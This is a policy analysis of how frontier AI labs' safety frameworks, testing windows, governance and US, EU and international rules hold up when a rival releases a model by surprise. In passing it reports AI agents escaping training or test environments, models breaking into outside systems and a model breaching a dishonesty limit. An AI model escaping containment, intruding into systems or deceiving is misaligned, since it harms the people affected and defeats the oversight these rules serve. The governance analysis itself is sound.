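Meta also closed several gaps that could have let a rival's release loosen its obligations, even though it had no clause about competitors. It used to rate a model Critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If Meta had the only model that could guide a small group through making a chemical weapon, and a rival then released an equally helpful one, Meta's model would no longer be unique and would drop below Critical. Meta now mainly tests whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, though it kept the old wording in one of the two routes to a Critical rating.

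Meta's first framework had two other, less obvious gaps. It was limited to harms that nobody could already cause with "existing tools and resources", and a rival's new model might count as one of those tools. Meta now compares the harm with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". The first framework also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so if a rival had suddenly released a much more capable model, Meta's next model could have fallen outside the framework. The second framework also covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's earlier models, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

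### Competitor clauses compared

| Lab | Trigger | Proof required | Public notice | Minimum left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, by OpenAI itself | Public acknowledgement, not necessarily in advance | Safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Similar models elsewhere have weaker protections or security | None specified | None | Remaining risk that the lab finds acceptable |
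| Meta | No express clause | – | A report with each release explains the risk rating | Risk of "moderate or lower" |
| Anthropic | Works in reverse: duties grow if Anthropic leads or its rivals are careful | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | A Risk Report compares Anthropic with its rivals if it relies on their risks | Existing ASL-3 protections |

For misuse risks, Google DeepMind could adjust most easily after a surprise release, because the comparison with rivals is one factor in an internal judgement and the lab doesn't have to tell anyone about it. For risks from models that automate AI research, it compares only its security with that of others. OpenAI would at least have to announce an adjustment under its clause.

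Unlike OpenAI's minimum, Meta's doesn't change when a rival releases a model, and part of it is numerical. On a test of questions that could help with biological weapons, Meta expects a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta calls these figures illustrative, and 40% is a low bar for a subject this dangerous, but readers would notice if Meta changed them.

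A better clause would combine OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment with a fixed minimum like Meta's. It should also require the lab to test the rival's model before citing that model's weak safeguards as a reason to loosen its own. Testing would take at least a few days, so the lab couldn't loosen its safeguards on the day of the rival's launch.

### A minimum evaluation window

A lab could promise its testers a minimum time with the near-final model, say 20 working days. No leading lab appears to have done so. Google DeepMind did set targets for how often to test in its first framework, aiming to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025, it had replaced these targets with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly".

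Meta's rule for testing hacking ability works a little like a minimum window. Its testers begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds within ten attempts on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it until testers complete harder tests, including attacks on a network of several machines with standard defences. Many strong models should reach the 75% threshold, because a model that succeeds in only about 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.87^10).

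Meta's rule protects the content of the tests but not the time spent on them, so a lab under pressure could call the harder tests complete after fewer attempts. A minimum testing window would protect the time, but the lab could start the window on an early version of the model and keep training it. The lab should therefore publish both a minimum time and a list of tests, and restart the relevant tests if the model changes substantially.

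The added delay depends on how long the lab already tests. If it gives outsiders two or three weeks, 20 working days would add a week or two per model. A lab that develops several models at once could still release them as often, but each would come out later. Four weeks of tests would be excessive for many small updates, but exempting them would invite the kind of argument OpenAI made about GPT-4.1, that a model isn't "frontier" and so needs less.

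### No looser rules between testing and release

A lab could also promise to release each model under the safety framework in force when testing began, unless a newer version is stricter. No leading lab appears to have made this promise either. OpenAI replaced its framework one day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under such a promise, both labs would have had to apply their old rules to those models.

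This would usually be a small burden on the lab. The burden would be heavy if a rule turned out to be faulty halfway through the tests, because the lab would have to follow it for one more launch.

If managers could no longer rewrite a rule after a rival's release, they would be tempted to reinterpret it, as OpenAI did with its safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. The lab should therefore write down, before testing begins, which rules apply to the model and which results would trigger each safeguard. OpenAI already sets some of these test scores in advance.

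### Public notice before any loosening

Labs generally publish a looser rule when it takes effect or shortly before, but they could announce it 20 working days ahead. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta promises such notice, and OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't require it. Meta does promise to log a justification for changes. In the log for its 2026 version, however, Meta describes how "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" without giving a reason.

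Notice also depends on a lab admitting that a change loosens a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had justified the reassessment rule behind the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think by explaining that a material improvement might undermine its reasons for thinking a model safe. In April 2026, two months after the dispute, it turned that explanation into a second condition, so it now has to reassess an improved model only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine those reasons. The new text describes the process more fully, but it gives staff another reason to decide that an assessment isn't necessary. In the list of changes, Google DeepMind mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

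For this reason, someone outside the team that drafts a change, such as the board or an external reviewer, should decide whether it counts as loosening.

Advance notice requires almost no work, but it has drawbacks. Rivals might learn from an announcement that a lab's next model was close to a threshold, and critics would have weeks to attack the change before it took effect. A lab would want an exception for emergencies, and it would probably treat a rival's surprise release as an emergency. If an exception is necessary, it should cover only changes that reduce risk, such as withdrawing a model without the usual procedure.

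### A committee that can delay a launch

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders no longer be able to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Other labs have been less clear about who could stop a launch. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, decides whether to approve a model. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Meta doesn't give it a veto over individual launches. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not establish which body could halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if it relies heavily on rivals' risks, which gives them influence over some decisions to proceed.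 Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% on having an executive dedicated to risk, and that seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

After a rival's release, executives could tell such a committee what the company was losing with each day of delay, but nobody would know what the unfinished tests would find. If the committee can only object, it has to justify a delay with evidence that doesn't exist yet. A lab could avoid this by requiring the committee's approval for every major launch, so that a launch would wait while the committee was undecided. OpenAI already applies the same principle to alarms from Astra's monitors.

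The committee would need its own technical staff to read the results. It would sometimes delay a safe model and could also be too lenient.

### Outside reviewers who publish their access dates

METR has published the dates on which it received some of OpenAI's models. Among the labs, Meta has made the most relevant written promise, which is that its reports will describe the time and resources spent on evaluations and the access it gave to internal and external evaluators. But Meta does this reporting itself, and the promise doesn't cover how much time the evaluators were supposed to have.

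Publishing both the planned and the actual dates would have little downside for a lab. The dates might reveal something about its development schedule, so reviewers could wait until the model is public to publish them.

A lab in a hurry could respond by giving reviewers less access, not inviting them, or using a confidentiality agreement to keep them quiet. All of this would be harder under legally required audits, or under a contract that covers several models, fixes the number of review days and lets the reviewer publish them. Even so, a reviewer can't stop a launch by publishing dates. Publication would mainly influence managers who know in advance that a cut in review time will become public.

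### A rival's release on day 8

Suppose a lab has given its testers 20 working days with a near-final model. On day 8 a rival releases a stronger model, and on day 12 the lab's head of product asks to launch that evening. The schedule below is invented.

| Test | Scheduled days | Done by the end of day 12 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous abilities | 1–4 | 4 of 4 days | None |
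| Biologists try to get help with a weapon | 3–10 | 8 of 8 days | None |
| Simulated attacks on company networks | 5–14 | 8 of 10 days | 2 days |
| An outside evaluator tests for sabotage | 6–17 | 7 of 12 days | 5 days |
| Experts attack the finished safeguards | 11–18 | 2 of 8 days | 6 days |
| Staff repeat doubtful tests and review the results | 19–20 | 0 of 2 days | 2 days |

The early launch would shorten the testing window by 40% but remove three-quarters of the test attacks on the safeguards, because these tend to come late, once staff have built the safeguards. The lab would know fairly well how dangerous its model was but have little idea whether its safeguards worked.

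With a minimum testing window, the lab would refuse the request and launch eight working days later. A freeze on the rules would prevent managers from lowering the standard for the safeguards or redefining the model as a minor update. But a freeze alone might not stop the earlier launch, because the frozen rules might not set a minimum length for testing.

Under the notice period, a looser rule announced on the day of the rival's release would take effect on day 28, too late for a launch on day 20. The same is true of a change announced on any day of the testing. If the notice period is at least as long as the window, a lab can't respond to a surprise by loosening a rule for the model it is testing unless it also postpones the launch. A notice period of that length would therefore have much the same effect as a freeze, except that managers could still reinterpret the existing rules.

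The committee could refuse the request, or it could let a few vetted partners use the model from day 12 while the tests continued, and keep the public launch on day 20. Google DeepMind already allows small releases to trusted testers without a full assessment if its governance body accepts the risk. A limited release would give the lab something to announce. It could also improve safety if the rival's model was good at hacking and defenders needed help quickly.

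The outside evaluator would eventually report that it had received seven of its twelve planned days. By then it would be too late to restore the other five, but customers and regulators would know how much weight to give the results.

If a lab adopted only two of the five measures, it should choose the minimum window and the notice period. The window creates a definite obligation, and the notice period keeps the lab from repealing that obligation in time for a launch it would delay. The chief executive could still break both rules on day 12 to gain eight working days, but would have to do so openly.

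## Agreements and laws that bind several labs at once

A lab that follows its own testing rules may lose customers to a rival that never made any. If it breaks them to keep up, it risks embarrassment but seldom a penalty. A law or joint agreement could penalize labs for breaking testing rules and hold their rivals to the same ones.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to test a new model fully or cut testing short. The invented numbers below stand for how well each lab does.

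| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B tests fully, lab A gets 4 points by cutting its testing and 3 by testing fully. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by testing fully. A gains one point by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

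A promise by one lab doesn't solve the problem. If lab A binds itself to test fully, lab B still does better by cutting its testing, and A ends up with a payoff of 1. Anthropic feared a similar outcome when it gave up its pause commitment.

Suppose a regulator takes *p* points from any lab that cuts its testing. Cutting is then worth 4 − *p* instead of 4 if the other lab tests, and 2 − *p* instead of 2 if it doesn't. If *p* is greater than 1, testing is better in both cases, so both labs test, both get 3, and neither loses any points. A lab could therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring testing that it refuses to do alone.

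The penalty must be larger if the regulator misses some offences. If a lab gains 1 point by cutting its testing and the regulator catches only one offence in four, the penalty for each offence caught must exceed 4 points. Surprise releases raise the necessary penalty further. Suppose the expected penalty is 1.5 points, which is enough in an ordinary month. If a rival's launch doubles the gain from cutting to 2 points, the lab will cut its testing and accept the penalty. To prevent this, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cutting when that gain is at its highest.

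The model leaves out the commercial value of reliability. Banks and software companies will pay for an AI system that doesn't malfunction, and if a reputation for careful testing were worth more than one point, labs would test fully without any penalty. Labs also compete repeatedly, so they could reward each other's caution, but only if they could see how long their rivals had tested. The numbers also omit the harm a dangerous AI system does to everyone else, so even the outcome the labs like best may involve too little testing.

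*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which OpenAI argues for shared rules. After an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September. It wrote in the post that acting alone in this way came "at a real competitive cost".

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and compares it with the other two. In the European Union, labs can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

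| Law or code | Applies from | Main duties | Does it stop a lab from loosening its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers; report critical incidents within 15 days | No, but the lab must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
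| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, though an auditor may draw attention to it |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Decide before release whether the risks are acceptable; report to the EU's AI Office | Partly, because the lab must still justify its decisions to a regulator |

The state laws mostly let each lab decide what its framework says. Under California's SB 53, a lab could loosen a rule on the day of a rival's release, launch its own model the next day, and publish its reasons four weeks later. Advance notice would prevent this, but the law doesn't require it.

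SB 53 makes it unlawful for a lab to ignore a rule that is in its framework. In August 2025, four months before the law took effect, xAI launched a coding model that broke the company's published limit on dishonesty. Today the same conduct could lead to a fine if the limit were part of the framework that xAI maintains under the law. But the law also gives labs a legal reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

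Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on what OpenAI had published, and a lab that shortened its tests without saying so might never face a complaint. Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor could ask when testing started and stopped. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls Illinois's law the first state law to require such audits.

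The EU Code goes furthest, because signatories have to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable as well as follow a procedure. But each lab defines acceptable risk for itself, so a loose definition could still permit a hurried launch. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

### Separate documents for the regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance document separate from their better-known safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and in the announcement called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

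OpenAI's two documents differ in ways that affect what a regulator could enforce.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but only in an exploratory way |
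| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Halting development | Required at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty |
| Competitor clause | Yes | No |

The compliance document covers much smaller disasters and gives OpenAI no express permission to lower its safeguards because of a rival. In those respects it is the stricter of the two. But the duty to halt development, OpenAI's strongest promise, is only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could delete it without changing a word of the document it wrote for the regulators. (In September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, still wrote that the framework required OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard.)

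OpenAI can also change its compliance document fairly easily. It promises to assess the document at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process. A board committee receives material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to reject them.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026 and dropped its pause commitment. The law did not prevent the change. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification, which is roughly what it did with the voluntary policy.

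### A million dollars and a day's delay

California can fine a lab up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the temptation, because a lab that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, and some customers will buy the new one later. But the fine would matter only if delay cost very little. If breaking a rule saved a lab ten days, a $1 million fine that it was certain to pay would deter it only if each day of delay cost less than $100,000, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

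The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A fine of that size could outweigh the gain from launching a week or two early if the lab expected the Commission to impose it.

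Besides a state fine, a lab that breaks the law may face lawsuits, lose business customers and have to explain itself to investors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such consequences may deter a lab preparing to sell shares more than the fine does. But they are much harder to predict, so a manager under pressure may discount them.

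### The White House accord

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump on 29 September 2026 and signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Basu describes a one-page pact prompted by a run of alarming safety failures.

The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models broke into outside systems. Duball adds that, according to emails the newspaper saw, the executives had asked for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. This is further evidence that haste can weaken safety work, though no rival's release appears in the account.

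In an accord to "self-police" AI development, top tech firms promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, though it leaves open the possibility that the steps will become law.

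The administration has since created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

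On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires audits.

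That would be useful, but each company hires its own auditor and could presumably replace one that was too strict. The reported terms set no minimum testing time and no common threshold, so a lab that cut its tests short after a rival's launch could still comply if its internal controls allowed the shorter tests. The companies may treat the accord as more binding than it looks, since the government forced Anthropic's best models offline in June. But a threat that depends on whether an administration chooses to act is a poor substitute for a known penalty, especially when the president has promised never to "stifle" the technology.

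### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative, on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

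The words "where appropriate" let a lab decide that testing is inappropriate when a rival has just launched something better. The shared alerts are more promising, because a lab that learns a rival's model escaped from its test environment has a reason to check its own systems, regardless of competition.

### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Labs that want to go further than the Paris Call may run into competition law. American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or divide up markets, and an agreement between two labs to delay releasing their models for extra tests might look like a restriction of output.

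Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a legal case can deter labs from cooperating, even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead suggests that labs could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share computing power for safety research, and agree to pause development if a model crosses a threshold. The agreed pause probably carries the greatest legal risk, and it is also what a lab would most need after a surprise release. Labs can evidently test one another's models already, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran a trial in 2025.

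A promise in OpenAI's charter would raise even more serious antitrust questions. If another careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is nearly the reverse of a competitor clause, because a rival's lead would oblige OpenAI to cooperate. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough, and antitrust regulators would take an interest if two leading firms stopped competing.

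Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption. An exemption can remove a legal deterrent to cooperation, but labs would still need a reason to cooperate. In the two-lab game, each lab would still gain a point by promising full tests and then cutting them. The labs would have to add their own penalty. For example, each could deposit a large sum that it would lose if an independent reviewer found it had released a model early.

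An exemption from competition law could also harm customers, because labs that meet to discuss pauses could also discuss prices. Felstead wants legal protection for safety work while keeping the core of competition policy, and lists price fixing and market allocation among the concerns. A narrow exemption for tests, incidents and pauses would be safer than a general one for anything the labs call safety.

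### Two proposals from the labs

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for rules that would apply to their competitors too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He cited the rapid progress since the summer as one reason, and wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". In November he proposed five principles for legislation. As listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include risk assessments and audits, evaluators who work inside a lab with almost the same access as employees, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

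The speed limit is the most revealing about promises a lab makes alone. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. So Anthropic is prepared to accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to accept it too. The two-lab game predicts a gap of this kind, though a cynic could say that it is easy to propose a law that may never pass.

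Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, and what would happen to those that didn't.

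OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Labs would have to use the same text for their scores to be comparable. A more serious problem is that perplexity is a poor measure of particular dangers. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by changing its training, and a lab could presumably make a model better at hacking without changing its perplexity much. A shared limit would therefore also need tests of dangerous abilities.

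After a rival's surprise release, a limit of this kind would have a major advantage over OpenAI's competitor clause. OpenAI's safeguards would depend on the abilities of its own model, regardless of what the rival released, and the rival would have to apply them too.

| Effort | Trigger | Who verifies | Penalty | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A run of safety failures | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | None | Microsoft, Amazon, foreign labs |
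| Paris Call | A French initiative | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None reported | The US, China, Google, Meta |
| Banks–Schiff exemption | Fear of antitrust cases | Depends on what labs agree | Depends on what labs agree | Any lab that prefers to compete |
| Amodei's proposals | Rapid progress since summer 2026 | Auditors and evaluators inside labs | Would depend on the law | Labs outside US jurisdiction |
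| OpenAI's proposal | The approach of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Every lab except OpenAI, so far |

### Whether joint rules would protect the largest labs

Rules can entrench the companies that help to write them. A hypothetical annual audit costing $10 million would take 2% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million a year, but only about 0.015% from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. New York's revenue threshold exempts smaller firms, but a company just above it would bear a much heavier burden, relative to its revenue, than the leaders.

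Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI supports the three state laws and Californian bills to set standards for independent assessors and auditors. It also wants mandatory national rules only for the few well-funded labs with the most capable systems. Exempting everyone else answers much of the objection about small firms but does less to address rivalry among the large ones.

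Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows every lab equally tends to preserve the labs' current ranking. Amodei's proposed wait is a partial exception, because the lab with the best model loses the most when it can't use that model for research. But Karpf's doubt is a good reason for legislators to set the length of the wait and for outsiders to check that labs observe it.

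### Rivals abroad

An American agreement doesn't bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. If two labs in the game test fully to avoid a penalty, a third lab that isn't subject to it can gain at their expense. How much this matters depends on how long the rule delays the other two.

UK AISI found that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long labs could delay a release without losing their lead. Twenty extra working days of testing would use up about a month of it. The foreign labs would get closer but probably not overtake anyone, so their absence from an agreement is a weak argument against a minimum testing time, though a much stronger one against a slowdown of several years by American labs alone.

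Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that reasoning but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a deal. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

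OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Governments have agreed to much less. In September the United States and China decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump explained why he wanted no further cooperation: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (quoted in Rugaber et al.).
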